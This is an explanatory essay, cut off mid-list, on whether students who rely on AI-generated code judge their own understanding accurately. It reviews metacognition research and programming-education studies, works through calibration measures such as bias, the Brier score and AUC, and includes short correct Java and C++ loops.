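# Do people who rely on generated code know how much they understand?

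## What would it mean for a student's confidence to be accurate?

Many students on programming courses now hand in code written partly or entirely by an AI system. Suppose a student submits a small browser game, mostly written by an AI tool, that passes all the instructor's tests, and the student feels confident. That confidence might be about the program, the student's understanding of it, or what the student could do next week without the tool. Psychologists have studied such self-judgements since the 1970s as part of metacognition (roughly, thinking about one's own thinking), and they have methods for scoring them against results. The same methods work for generated code, meaning code that an AI system produces and a person accepts, pastes or adapts. But interpreting a score requires knowing which judgement the student was making.

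How much of the work the student did depends on the tool. Inline completion suggests the next line or lines in the editor as the student types, and the student accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. Copilot brought inline completion into mainstream use, according to *Agentic Education* (2026), a paper on teaching people to work with coding agents. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT takes a question in ordinary language and returns explanations and code, which the student copies and adapts. A coding agent carries out an instruction by choosing and editing files, running commands and correcting its own errors until the task is done. GitHub now offers all of these under the Copilot name, and its agents can work without direct supervision, though they typically need a person's approval for sensitive steps such as running commands. So knowing that a student "used Copilot" is not enough to tell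 whether the student wrote most of the program or none of it.

### Four things to be confident about

The student with the browser game might believe that *the code is correct*. This is a claim about the program, not about the student's abilities. Passing the instructor's tests is good evidence for it, though tests cover only the cases someone thought to include.

The student might also believe *I understand it*. Understanding code, or code comprehension, means being able to say what it does, why it works and what changing it would do. A stronger belief is *I could write or change it alone*. This belief is about unaided competence, which is what the student can do without the tool.

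Students may also have a belief about how much the tool helped them, which compares how their work went with the tool to how it would have gone without it. Researchers can estimate the difference by comparing groups, or by having the same people work both ways. A student who has done one assignment once, with the tool, has no baseline for comparison.

A person can be right about one of these and wrong about another. The student may know that the game works but wrongly think they could explain the function that decides when the game ends. A classmate may know that they could not have written the game, and still overstate the hours the tool saved. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) makes the general point that two people may produce identical outputs and differ radically in how well they understand them.

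An experiment by Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, shows how far apart the first three can drift. They had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some worked with an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that would give only generic snippets of at most five lines, so that they had to do most of the writing themselves. The researchers then measured three things:

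- Correctness, by scoring the finished game against 15 rules that the students could not see.
- Understanding, with 12 questions about each student's own code, such as which functions it contained, what a given snippet was for, and how the page would behave if that snippet changed.
- The ability to carry on without the agent, by giving students 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, colours for the symbols and a reset button.

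Students with the agent produced more accurate games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a large gap by the usual conventions. They did slightly better than the chatbot group on the extension task, but worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of each student's starting code. Adding the game's score to a statistical model of comprehension barely improved the model when it already included the student's background knowledge and the tool they had used. An instructor who sees only the finished game therefore learns very little about what the student understands.

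(Strictly, nobody in that study worked alone. The researchers thought a ban on AI too hard to enforce, so everyone had the restricted chatbot for the extension task. It is a reasonable stand-in for unaided work, but a stand-in all the same.)

Another way to test understanding is to ask people to find errors planted in their code. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, did this with 35 students, academics and software developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method by hand and produced another with the help of a chat model. An experimenter then planted errors in both, for example by shifting a count by one or reversing a condition, and the participants searched for them. The researchers did not mention the search in advance, so that people would not study their code unusually hard. Participants found 11 per cent more of the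 planted errors in the code they had written themselves than in the code they had produced with the model, and finished the search 20 per cent faster. An advantage of this method is that the task stays the same whoever wrote the code. However, the results also depend on skill at spotting faults, and a person who could explain a function well might still miss a misplaced "plus one".

People keep these judgements apart to some degree. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed researchers who write code for their work and received 462 complete responses. Respondents rated their confidence in evaluating the code, in doing the task alone, and in the AI tool's ability to do it. Confidence in evaluating the code correlated at 0.30 with confidence in working alone and at 0.33 with confidence in the tool, so either rating accounts for only about a tenth of the variation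 in confidence in evaluating the code. Some of the remaining variation is surely noise, since a single rating from 1 to 5 is a crude measure, so the real overlap is probably larger. Still, the three ratings do not seem to measure the same feeling, and a researcher who measures one cannot infer the others from it.

### Monitoring, control and the timing of the question

According to Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, the developmental psychologist John Flavell popularised the idea of metacognition in the late 1970s while studying how children become aware of their own thinking. Later work relies most on the model in Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), which separates two levels of mental activity. The object level is where reading, remembering and solving happen, and the meta-level holds a model of how that work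 is going. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow of instructions back down. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

*Metacognitive aspects of memory* (Koriat, 2007) uses the example of a student preparing for an exam. The student reads, relates new material to old and tries to memorise it, while checking how well this is working and adjusting their approach. A student reading generated code does much the same. They look over a function and it seems to make sense (monitoring), so they move on without tracing it by hand (control).

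Poor monitoring matters mainly because people rely on monitoring to control how they study. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, people were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it with complete accuracy. They stopped far too early and recalled only 49 per cent. The experiment allowed only one round of study per item, and people who return to their notes over several days may do better. But stopping too early is a particular concern with generated code, because a student can stop reading with a single keystroke.

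Self-reports can still be informative. Nelson and Narens proposed treating people as imperfect instruments for measuring their own minds, much as an optics specialist might study a telescope to learn what it shows correctly and where it distorts. A student's "I get it" is then a reading, and the researcher's job is to find out how accurate that student's readings are.

The accuracy of a student's confidence can depend on whether it is measured before or after a test. Before the test, students can predict how many questions about the code they will get right. Psychologists call this prediction a judgement of learning when it concerns material the person has been learning. After the test, students can estimate how many they got right. They have more evidence by then, because they have seen the questions and may have noticed some they couldn't answer. The prediction is the one that matters when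 a student is deciding whether to study the code further. Students who estimate their scores well after a quiz may not have known beforehand that they needed to revise.

Asking students to predict their performance can also change that performance. *Measuring Memory and Metamemory* (2016) explains that a person who successfully recalls an item in order to judge it becomes more likely to recall it later. If researchers repeatedly ask students how well they know something, those students may end up knowing it better than students in an ordinary class would.

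### Trust is not reliance

Students judge the tool as well as the program and themselves. Researchers have often tried to infer this view of the tool from students' behaviour, which is risky. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of how people work with automatic systems from autopilots to paper mills, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude based on beliefs about what a system can do, while reliance is something a person does, such as accepting a suggestion. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, because workload, time pressure and the person's confidence in their own skill also affect it.

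A student with ten minutes to the deadline might accept a function they think is probably broken, relying on the tool while hardly trusting it. Another student might think the tool is excellent but write the function by hand for practice. Anyone who judged trust from a log of accepted suggestions would be wrong about both students.

Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, argue that software research has made this mistake by treating the rate at which developers accept generated code as a measure of trust. They point out that many developers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants but use them anyway. Tankelevitch and colleagues mention a similar finding from a study of AI-assisted chess, where players' confidence in themselves, rather than their confidence in the AI, predicted how much they relied on it.

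Overtrust means believing that a tool is right more often than it is. Students can also misjudge their own ability, believing they could have written the code themselves when they couldn't, and they can make either error without the other. A student who accepts a lot of generated code isn't necessarily mistaken about anything, if the code is good and the student knows its weak points.

### Scoring confidence

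A student's confidence is well calibrated when it matches their results. If a student says "70 per cent sure" about each of a large number of functions, and about 70 per cent of those functions turn out to be correct, the student is well calibrated at that level. Some authors use the word more loosely. *Metacognitive calibration when learning to program* (Hauswirth and Adamoli, 2017), a study of an undergraduate programming course, uses it for a learner's ability to assess their own understanding, rather than for a particular score.

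A student asks an AI tool for six functions and, before running any tests, states how likely each one is to be correct. The student then runs the tests to find out which ones are correct.

| Function | Stated chance of being correct | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| B | 90% | right | 0.01 |
| C | 80% | wrong | 0.64 |
| D | 80% | right | 0.04 |
| E | 60% | wrong | 0.36 |
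| F | 50% | wrong | 0.25 |

Bias is average confidence minus average success. The student's average confidence is 75 per cent and half the functions work, so the bias is +25 points. Bias is positive when a student is overconfident and negative when a student is underconfident.

Bias has an obvious weakness, which is that errors in opposite directions cancel. A student who was certain of a broken function and certain that a working one was broken would have a bias of zero, while being as wrong as it is possible to be. Measures of absolute accuracy avoid this by looking at how far each rating fell from its result, whatever the direction. The best known is the Brier score. To compute it, write each rating as a number between 0 and 1, score a correct function as 1 and an incorrect one as 0, square the difference, and average:

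Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

This student's squared errors add up to 1.31, and dividing by six gives a score of about 0.22, where zero is perfect. Someone who answered "50 per cent" every time would score 0.25, so by this measure the student did barely better than that. Function C alone accounts for nearly half of the student's total squared error.

But the student does know something, since the two functions they felt surest of both work and the two they doubted most are both broken. Discrimination is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, whatever its average level. (Some papers call it resolution or metacognitive sensitivity.) The most useful measure of it is AUC, or "area under the curve", named after the graph that researchers draw to calculate it. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence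 than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Random ratings give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

This example has three working functions and three broken ones, which gives nine pairs of one working and one broken function. The working function had the higher rating in eight of them. The ninth pair, C and D, counts as half because both were rated 80 per cent. The total is 8.5 out of 9, or an AUC of about 0.94. The student is badly overconfident but ranks the functions very well.

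Older studies mostly report a different measure of discrimination called gamma. It uses the same pairs. With C for the number of pairs in the right order and D for the number in the wrong order,

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

Gamma runs from −1 to +1, and its formula leaves out tied pairs. Our student has eight pairs in the right order and none in the wrong order, so gamma is exactly 1.0, a perfect score, even though the student gave a broken function and a working one the same rating. *New improved gamma* (Higham and Higham, 2018) shows how much ties can affect the result. It sorts one set of invented ratings into ten confidence bands, then five, then two, and gamma rises from 0.904 to 0.915 to 0.932 although the underlying ratings are the same. The paper recommends calculating gamma from the AUC instead, as twice the AUC minus one, which gives our student a more believable 0.89.

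Bias and discrimination can vary independently. Subtracting 25 points from each of the overconfident student's ratings removes the bias and improves the Brier score to about 0.16, but leaves the AUC at 0.94. The student who answers "50 per cent" for everything also has no bias, but their AUC is 0.5, and they would have no idea which function to recheck. The overall level of confidence matters more for deciding whether the whole program is fit to submit, while discrimination matters more for deciding where to spend the last half hour. The overconfident student would do rather well at the second task, because they would recheck E and F and find both broken.

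Programmers judging generated material are not always more confident when they are more accurate. Kaufman (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked programmers to judge assertions, which are short statements about what must be true at a given point in a program. They judged 74 per cent of correct assertions accurately but only 49 per cent of incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both cases. Lowering everyone's confidence by a fixed amount would have made them less overconfident without showing them where they were going wrong.

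### What a study has to collect

Six functions are enough to show the calculation but too few to judge anyone, because they give only nine pairs and reversing a single pair moves the AUC by 0.11. A real study needs many judgements from each person, and many studies do not have them. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, criticise the "one-shot" method, in which a person gives one overall rating that a researcher then compares with their score. A large gap might mean that the person is reluctant to admit to doing badly or that they cannot tell, and one rating per person cannot separate the two. The original evidence for the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the weakest performers overrate themselves most, came from this one-shot method. Some recent work collects both kinds of judgement. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*,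 Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) asked for a confidence rating after every answer and an estimate of the total score at the end.

Comparing discrimination between people who use AI and people who do not can also mislead, because discrimination depends partly on how well people do the task. Someone who is guessing cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones, because the right ones are correct only by chance. If an AI tool changes how many answers people get right, their AUC may change too, even if they are no better or worse at judging themselves. Fleming and Lau favour a measure that corrects for this by comparing a person's discrimination with the best possible at the same level of performance. A value of 1 is ideal, and 0.7 means that 30 per cent of the available evidence was lost when the person formed their confidence.

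A student's confidence is accurate when the score they expect matches the score they get, even if that score is low. Suppose students who write their own code expect to score 80 per cent on a quiz about it and do, while students who used an agent expect 55 per cent and score 55. The agent users understand their code much less well, which may be a serious problem for their education, but their bias is zero. If they had expected 80 and scored 55, they would have understood just as little and also been overconfident. The most common misreading of the evidence is to treat any fall in competence as miscalibration, even when confidence has fallen with it. Students whose scores rise with a tool can still be overconfident if their expectations rise faster.

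The tic-tac-toe experiment is a good case for applying the rule. The agent users understood their code less well, but when Balepur and colleagues asked them to rate their understanding, they also rated it lower. Across the students, self-ratings rose and fell with measured understanding. On this evidence, the agent harmed comprehension and the students noticed, so the result is not proof that AI gives students false confidence.

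The study cannot show whether the students' confidence fell as far as their understanding did. The students rated how far they agreed with a statement on a scale from 1 to 5, and there is no way to subtract a 3 on that scale from a quiz score. To make the comparison, the researchers would have had to ask each student to predict how many questions they would get right.

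## Why can a working answer make a learner feel more competent?

A student predicting a quiz score has to estimate how much they know. Most psychologists in this field think that people infer this from whatever cues are available at the time, such as how quickly an answer comes to mind or how easy a page is to read. Asher Koriat set out this view in 1997 as the cue-utilisation account. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) divides cues into feelings that come with thinking, such as ease or familiarity, and explicit beliefs, such as a student's belief that they are bad at loops.

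Cues are often helpful, since material that feels easy often is easy. A cue misleads when it is present during study but absent during the test. For example, an open textbook makes every answer feel easy to reach, but the student can't use it in a closed-book exam. Working code may be a cue of this kind, but nearly all the basic evidence comes from studies of word lists, household devices and search engines, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to code.

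### The answer beside the question

People find it hard to imagine not knowing something they know. In a 1990 experiment by Newton, people tapped out the rhythm of a familiar song and guessed how likely a listener was to name it. They guessed about 50 per cent, but listeners succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. Koriat and Bjork (2005), in *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study*, suspected that learners make the same mistake about their future selves, because they see the question and answer together while studying but only the question in the test.

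Three experiments tested this with pairs of words. In each, students saw one pair at a time for about four seconds. As soon as a pair vanished, they made a judgement of learning by estimating, from 0 to 100 per cent, how likely they were to recall the second word when shown the first. The test began about a minute after the last pair and showed only the first words.

The second experiment, with 20 students and 48 word pairs, gives the clearest result. It used pairs whose association runs mostly one way. When people see "kittens" and say the first word they think of, 72 per cent say "cats", but only 2 per cent say "kittens" when they see "cats". Koriat and Bjork showed some pairs in the easy direction (forward), some in the hard direction (backward), and some unrelated words.

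| Pairs | Predicted recall | Actual recall | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward (kittens, then cats) | 78.1% | 78.8% | −0.7 |
| Backward (cats, then kittens) | 75.7% | 60.3% | +15.4 |
| Unrelated | 37.3% | 24.3% | +13.0 |

The link between "cats" and "kittens" is obvious in either order when both words are visible, so the students gave the two kinds of pair almost the same rating. In the test, "cats" appears alone and brings to mind other words that compete with "kittens". The students needed to judge whether the first word would bring the second to mind, but they had judged how well the two went together.

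The other two experiments partly support this explanation. In one, 24 students studied unrelated, weakly associated and strongly associated pairs. Their average prediction was close to their average recall (61 against 58 per cent), but they overestimated their recall of the unrelated pairs and underestimated it for the strong ones. Koriat and Bjork had also expected overestimates for the weak pairs, but did not find them. In the other, 16 Hebrew speakers studied some pairs like "clean" and "soap", which look related when seen together, although people who see only the first word do not normally think of the second. They overestimated their recall of these pairs but predicted it accurately for true associates.

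These experiments are small, with 60 students in all, and a minute is a short delay before a test. More importantly, Koriat and Bjork themselves stress that seeing the answer does not make people overconfident in general. The answer was just as visible for the forward pairs, and students' predictions for those were almost perfect. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, cite Koriat and Bjork's paper for the claim that students are "systematically poor judges of their own learning", which is much broader than the results support. People can even be underconfident when they study the same list repeatedly, because their recall improves by more than they predict. Koriat, Ma'ayan and colleagues (2006) set out to explain this pattern in *Exploring a Mnemonic Debiasing Account of the Underconfidence-With-Practice Effect*.

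If this account is right, overconfidence should be worst for answers that look obvious once seen but are hard to produce from the question. Perhaps the closest example to programming is an anagram experiment that Koriat and Bjork describe. People who had solved an anagram themselves were quite good at predicting how hard others would find it, but those who could see the solution when they made the prediction were much worse.

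### When practice goes smoothly

Psychologists call the feeling of ease in reading or thinking "fluency". It reflects a learner's current performance, which is only a rough guide to later performance. Koriat, Bjork and colleagues (2004) told different groups to expect a test immediately, the next day or a week later. The groups predicted about the same recall, but the group that waited a week predicted over 50 per cent and recalled less than 20. When the researchers asked the same person about several delays, the predictions did fall as the delay grew. The students surely knew that people forget, but they did not use that knowledge until the question drew their attention to it.

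Robert Bjork's term "desirable difficulties" covers conditions that make practice harder but improve later performance. Koriat and Bjork cite an experiment by Simon and Bjork (2001) in which people learned three keystroke patterns on a number pad. Some practised one pattern at a time, and others practised all three mixed together. Those who practised one at a time did better during the session but worse a day later, even though they had predicted that they would do better. They took their smooth practice as a sign of learning, when it was partly a result of the schedule.

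*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT. They did better than other students during practice but worse on the exam without ChatGPT, and they did not recognise the decline.

Making material harder to read would not necessarily help. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite a well-known finding that people reason better about problems printed in a degraded font, supposedly because the difficulty makes them think harder. In 2015, Meyer and colleagues pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found that the font had no effect on how many problems people solved. In Simon and Bjork's experiment, the useful difficulty came from having to switch between the patterns, which is part of the skill.

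### Knowing what something does

Learners can also think they understand how something works better than they do. In a 2002 study by Rozenblit and Keil, participants learned what shallow, partial and deep understanding look like on a 7-point scale, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they had tried to explain. Gaviria and Corredor give the size of the fall as 0.49 standard deviations, conventionally a medium effect. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as capital cities.

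One proposed explanation is that people mistake knowing what an object does for knowing how it works. Expertise may not prevent this mistake. Gaviria and Corredor report a finding that graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree subjects, such as object-oriented programming, but not everyday topics.

The basic effect replicates well. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found it again in three preregistered experiments with 240, 327 and 264 people. But they also found that people who had tried to explain how a zipper works then reported knowing less about how snow forms. On the usual account, explaining something exposes the gaps in one's knowledge of that thing, which does not obviously predict a fall for snow. Perhaps failing at one explanation makes people more modest in general. People also tend to give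 lower ratings the second time they answer a question, whatever happens in between, so the second and third experiments included a comparison group that explained nothing.

Researchers have had less success identifying who has the illusion and about which topics. Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found that it was stronger for topics people feel they ought to know about, but they did not replicate this in the 2024 study, with 255 students.

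The usual experiment compares one self-rating with another, so it shows that people changed their minds, but not which rating was more accurate or by how much. It also gives no bias score like those Koriat and Bjork could calculate.

### Counting the internet's knowledge as one's own

Unlike word lists and zippers, search engines are an outside source that does part of the work. In 2015, Fisher, Goddu and Keil published nine experiments on how searching affects people's view of their own knowledge. Some people answered questions by searching the web and others answered from memory, and then both groups rated how well they could answer questions on other subjects. As Flanagin and Lew (2023) summarise the result, people who had searched for answers about, say, the phases of the moon thought themselves better at answering questions about American history. The change of subject matters because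 reading about the moon does teach people about the moon, but it teaches them nothing about American history.

In *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated and extended this finding in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. Something about searching must therefore raise confidence beyond the effect of reading a good explanation.

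*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight more experiments, with 1,917 people. Using Google made people more confident in their own memory. It also made them too optimistic about how much they would know without the internet, according to Ward's summary (reprinted on Deric Bownds' MindBlog, 2021). This second result is the closest in this literature to people judging how competent they are without help.

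The finding that searching raises people's opinion of their own knowledge is easy to confuse with a related claim that has failed to replicate. A much-cited 2011 paper in *Science* reported that hard trivia questions make people think of the internet, which then slows their responses to internet-related words in a reaction-time task. Two later attempts did not reproduce this result, and Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions*, tried again and found no conclusive support for it. Because the 2011 claim was about what comes to mind when people lack an answer, its failure to replicate is not evidence against the finding about searching.

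*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, suggests that asking an AI system questions may have the same effect as using a search engine. This is plausible, but the essay argues for it without data.

### One loop, from exercise to submission

Suppose an exercise supplies a list of daily temperatures and asks how many days were warmer than the day before. The student pastes the exercise into a chat assistant and gets back this piece of Java:

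```java
int rises = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < temps.length - 1; i++) {
    if (temps[i + 1] > temps[i]) {
        rises++;
    }
}
```

The loop compares each day with the next and adds one to `rises` whenever the next day is warmer. The tricky part is the `- 1` in the second line, which stops the loop one place early because the last day has no next day. Without it, the program would still compile but would crash when it reached the last day.

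Kobler and colleagues examined 500 conversations between students and AI tools and found that students mainly used the tools to get answers. When a tool was built into the course, students often pasted in assignment questions word for word and asked for solutions.

When the student reads the loop beside the exercise, the `- 1` looks natural, as "kittens" does beside "cats". Next week, a similar exercise may not bring the `- 1` to mind. Researchers have established this kind of overconfidence for word pairs, but extending it to code is an inference. Koriat and Bjork's results suggest that it should not happen with every loop. If a student would have written much the same loop unaided, the exercise brings it to mind, as in a forward pair, and confidence is reasonable.

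The student can also say what the loop is for. The name `rises` makes that almost obvious, but it doesn't show where the loop has to stop. If people confuse purpose with mechanism in code as they do with zippers, the student will believe they understand the loop better than their explanation of it would show. The finding about graduates and object-oriented programming is a little closer to this case, but it concerned a programming concept, not a particular piece of code, let alone generated code.

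When the program compiles and the tests pass, the student may take this as a sign that they understand the code. In *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings*, people who took an easy quiz rated their own knowledge higher afterwards, people who took a hard one rated it lower, and a control group's ratings did not change. But those people had answered the questions themselves. The search experiments are a better match because people's self-ratings rose even though their success came partly from outside help. However, neither set of experiments involved running software tests.

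The errors a student doesn't see may matter just as much. Someone writing this loop alone might forget the `- 1`, watch the program crash and have to find out why. The crash would teach them the rule and show them that they hadn't known it. The generated loop doesn't crash. Fisher made a similar point about search engines to NPR in *Searching Online May Make You Think You're Smarter Than You Are* (2015): "We are not forced to face our own ignorance." This step of the argument is the least secure, because none of these experiments removed the errors from a task while keeping everything else the same. Simon and Bjork's keystroke experiment comes nearest, since smoother practice went with higher predictions and worse results. Prather and colleagues' classroom observations of beginners bear on this step more directly.

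Finally, the student submits the program and decides whether to review the loop before next week's quiz. If they judge as people did in the experiment on delays, they will go by how well they seem to know the loop now and make little allowance for forgetting it over the week. Applying that result to code is also an inference, but a fairly safe one, since there is no obvious reason why people would be better at predicting that they will forget a loop than a word.

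### A student who knows the tool did it

The student knows that the assistant wrote the loop, so a sensible student might take the passing tests as evidence of the assistant's ability and not their own. They might even lose confidence because they needed help with six lines of code. The discounting prediction is therefore that a working answer from a tool leaves learners no more confident than before, and possibly less.

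In the cue-utilisation account, learners' beliefs are also cues, and they can affect predictions even when they are false. Gaviria and Corredor describe an experiment in which researchers led people to believe that the colour of a word affected how they processed it. People's predictions of their own recall then varied with colour, although colour made no difference to what they recalled. A student who firmly believes "I learn nothing from code I didn't write" could lower their predictions in the same way, and could easily lower them too far.

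There is some direct evidence for discounting in programming. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, students who used an agent rated their own understanding lower than the other students rated theirs, so they evidently did not take a working game as proof of understanding.

But discounting the tool's contribution is hard. Students have to think of it when they judge themselves, and people who knew about forgetting did not take it into account until a question prompted them. Students also have to remember what the tool contributed. *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*, an article by PsyPost, describes one of Ward's experiments, in which people answered questions using Google or Wikipedia. They later saw 50 old questions and 20 new ones, and had to say whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or from the internet. The Google users were less accurate than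 the Wikipedia users, and more often credited their own memory with something they had found online. Ward's explanation is that Google provides answers so seamlessly that people fail to notice the source. If that is right, discounting should be easier with a chat assistant in a separate window than with inline completion, which puts suggestions among the student's own lines, though none of these studies tested that comparison.

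To decide between the two predictions, researchers could randomly assign students to write the temperature loop or to receive it, giving the writers enough help that everyone ends up with the same working code. Before any test, each student would predict their score on questions about the loop and how well they could write a variation without the tool, such as counting the days that were warmer than both the day before and the day after.

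The researchers would then compare the two groups' bias. If the students who received the loop were more overconfident than those who wrote it, that would mean the working answer had misled them, even if they were less confident than the writers. Equal bias would mean they had discounted the tool's help by about the right amount, and lower bias would mean they had discounted it too much. Each prediction could also be right about a different judgement, since students might be realistic about what they could write alone but overestimate how much they understand.

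That experiment would measure the error without showing which cue caused it. To identify the cue, researchers could give everyone the same generated loop and change one thing at a time. They could show the passing tests to only half the students. If those students predicted higher quiz scores than the others but did no better, seeing the code work would be inflating their confidence. Researchers could also remind half the students, just before the prediction, that an AI system wrote the code. If the reminder lowered predictions, students can discount the tool's help but do not reliably do so unprompted. Finally, researchers could ask some students for the prediction immediately and others a week later, to see whether discounting fades as people forget which lines they wrote.

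## What changed when beginners were given Copilot and ChatGPT?

Programming students misjudged their own work before AI tools could write it for them. If Copilot users are overconfident, we can't tell whether Copilot contributed unless we know how overconfident students are without it.

Hauswirth and Adamoli were already recording students' self-assessments and requests for help in 2017, in two runs of a second-semester course taught with very different methods. Two later studies give a better idea of how large the error in students' self-assessments was. Both came out in 2024, but nearly all their data predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

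### Students judging code they wrote themselves

The more useful of the two studies, *Exploring Students' Self-Confidence in Their Programming Solutions* (Strickroth, 2024), uses data from a first-semester Java course in Munich in the winter of 2021–22. Students could upload a program and request an automatic syntax test, which checked whether it followed the rules of the language, or a function test, which checked whether it did what the assignment asked. Just before showing the result, the system asked students how confident they were that the test would pass, on a slider from 1 ("very uncertain") to 100 ("very certain"). The 371 students gave 1,867 ratings.

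| Type of test | Ratings | Average confidence | Tests passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 881 | 87 | 89% | −2 |
| Function | 986 | 81 | 51% | +30 |
| Both | 1,867 | 84 | 69% | +15 |

The students judged their syntax with almost no bias but were badly overconfident about whether their programs worked. A likely reason is that programming editors flag syntax errors, so most students already knew whether they would pass the syntax test. To find out whether the program worked, they had to think of their own tests.

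The slider is not strictly a scale of probability, so the differences are approximate. But "very certain" is a clear answer, and students who chose it still failed 39 per cent of function tests. The ratings were somewhat informative, since students passed 57 per cent of the function tests they rated above 66, compared with 18 per cent of those they rated lower.

The overconfidence did not fade during the semester. Between the first and last of the five assignments Strickroth analysed, average confidence in function tests fell from 91 to 81, while the pass rate fell from 79 to 45 per cent, so the gap tripled. The later assignments were probably harder, though, and the last one had only 49 function-test ratings. Some failures may also have been trivial, since a typo in a program's output could make it fail a function test.

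The other study, *Novice programmers inaccurately monitor the quality of their work* (Cloude, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), followed an introductory Java course at an American university over three semesters. When submitting their homework, students compared themselves with their classmates by predicting their own grade and the class average. Among the 98 students in the main analysis, more ranked themselves too low on the easiest homework, and more ranked themselves too high on the hardest. The researchers had expected the reverse, a form of the "hard-easy effect", in which people rank themselves too high on easy tasks and too low on hard ones.

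Difficulty may not explain the switch from ranking too low to ranking too high. The switch happened between the first homework and the second, and the balance didn't change significantly after that, even though the fourth homework was much harder than the second. The first homework was the easiest, but students also did it before they had seen any class averages. Cloude and colleagues suggest that students took the first published average as a guide to their classmates' ability and stuck to it.

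Students rarely ranked themselves accurately, and none did so on more than one of the four homeworks. Students who often ranked themselves too low did better in the second exam, although only three ranked themselves too low on all four homeworks.

Strickroth cites a 2010 study by Alaoutinen and Smolander in which programming students assessed their own knowledge quite accurately. Still, the Munich figures leave little doubt that beginners could be very overconfident about code they had written themselves.

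Because those students had written the code themselves, what they believed about the program was closely linked to what they believed about their own ability. A program that passed was good evidence that they could write one like it. A passing program is weaker evidence of this when students use an AI tool.

### Thirty-five minutes without AI

The best-known evidence about beginners and AI comes from two lab studies of the same C++ problem, one without AI tools and one with them. The problem, called "More Positive or Negative", asks for a program that reads whole numbers until the user enters zero, then reports whether more of them were positive or negative. The main part of a solution is short:

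```cpp
int num, pos = 0, neg = 0;
cin >> num;
while (num != 0) {
    if (num > 0) pos++;
    else neg++;
    cin >> num;
}
```

The loop adds one to `pos` or `neg` for each number and stops at zero. The program then only has to compare the two totals.

Prather (2018), in *Beyond Automated Assessment*, describes the first study, which took place in spring 2017. It involved 31 students from an introductory course that Prather taught. In the sixth week, each of them came in alone and had 35 minutes to solve the problem while thinking aloud. They submitted their code to Athene, an automatic marking tool that compiles a program and runs it against a series of tests. Most of the students succeeded, but ten or eleven did not. (The dissertation gives both figures, and the later study uses 11.)

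Feedback could mislead students even without AI. One student, whom Prather calls Wayne, had confused the problem with an earlier exercise about even and odd numbers. He kept adding to his code to satisfy one test after another. After 31 minutes, when he had passed ten tests, he reread the instructions and saw his mistake. He finished two minutes later.

Prather identified five "metacognitive difficulties" from sessions like this one:

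| Difficulty | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Forming | The student is working on the right problem but has a wrong idea of how to approach it. |
| Assumption | The student has a sound idea of how to solve a different problem. |
| Dislodging | The wrong idea survives even when the student rereads the instructions. |
| Location | The student has rushed or skipped earlier steps and thinks they are further along than they are. |
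| Achievement | The student won't give up a wrong solution because it seems nearly finished. |

The first three are mainly about understanding the problem. Location and Achievement are monitoring errors, in which the student misjudges how close they are to finishing. Wayne's mistake began as an Assumption, but he might have noticed it sooner if passing the tests had not made him think he was nearly done.

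### The same problem with Copilot and ChatGPT

In April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2023) watched 19 introductory programming students use Copilot for the first time, on a homework problem based on the game Minesweeper. *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* describes two new ways of working. Some students were "shepherding" Copilot towards a solution and wrote little from scratch. Others were "drifting", moving from one wrong suggestion to the next until they were lost. Most students thought Copilot would help them write code faster, but they also worried about relying on it and not understanding the code it wrote. That general worry doesn't mean they would notice the problem in their own work.

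In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2017 study, but let students use Copilot and ChatGPT. Of the 27 students on an introductory course, 21 took part for extra credit. They had the same problem, marking tool and 35 minutes. An eye tracker recorded where they looked, so the researchers could tell, for example, whether a student had read ChatGPT's explanation or gone straight to the code. The instructor, who was one of the researchers, had used both tools in class from early in the course and often discussed their mistakes, so these students had probably heard more about the tools' weaknesses than most beginners.

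Twenty of the 21 finished. Even so, the researchers judged that ten students had struggled, including the one who ran out of time. They saw all five of the earlier difficulties again and added three new ones:

- Interruption: constant suggestions keep the student from concentrating.
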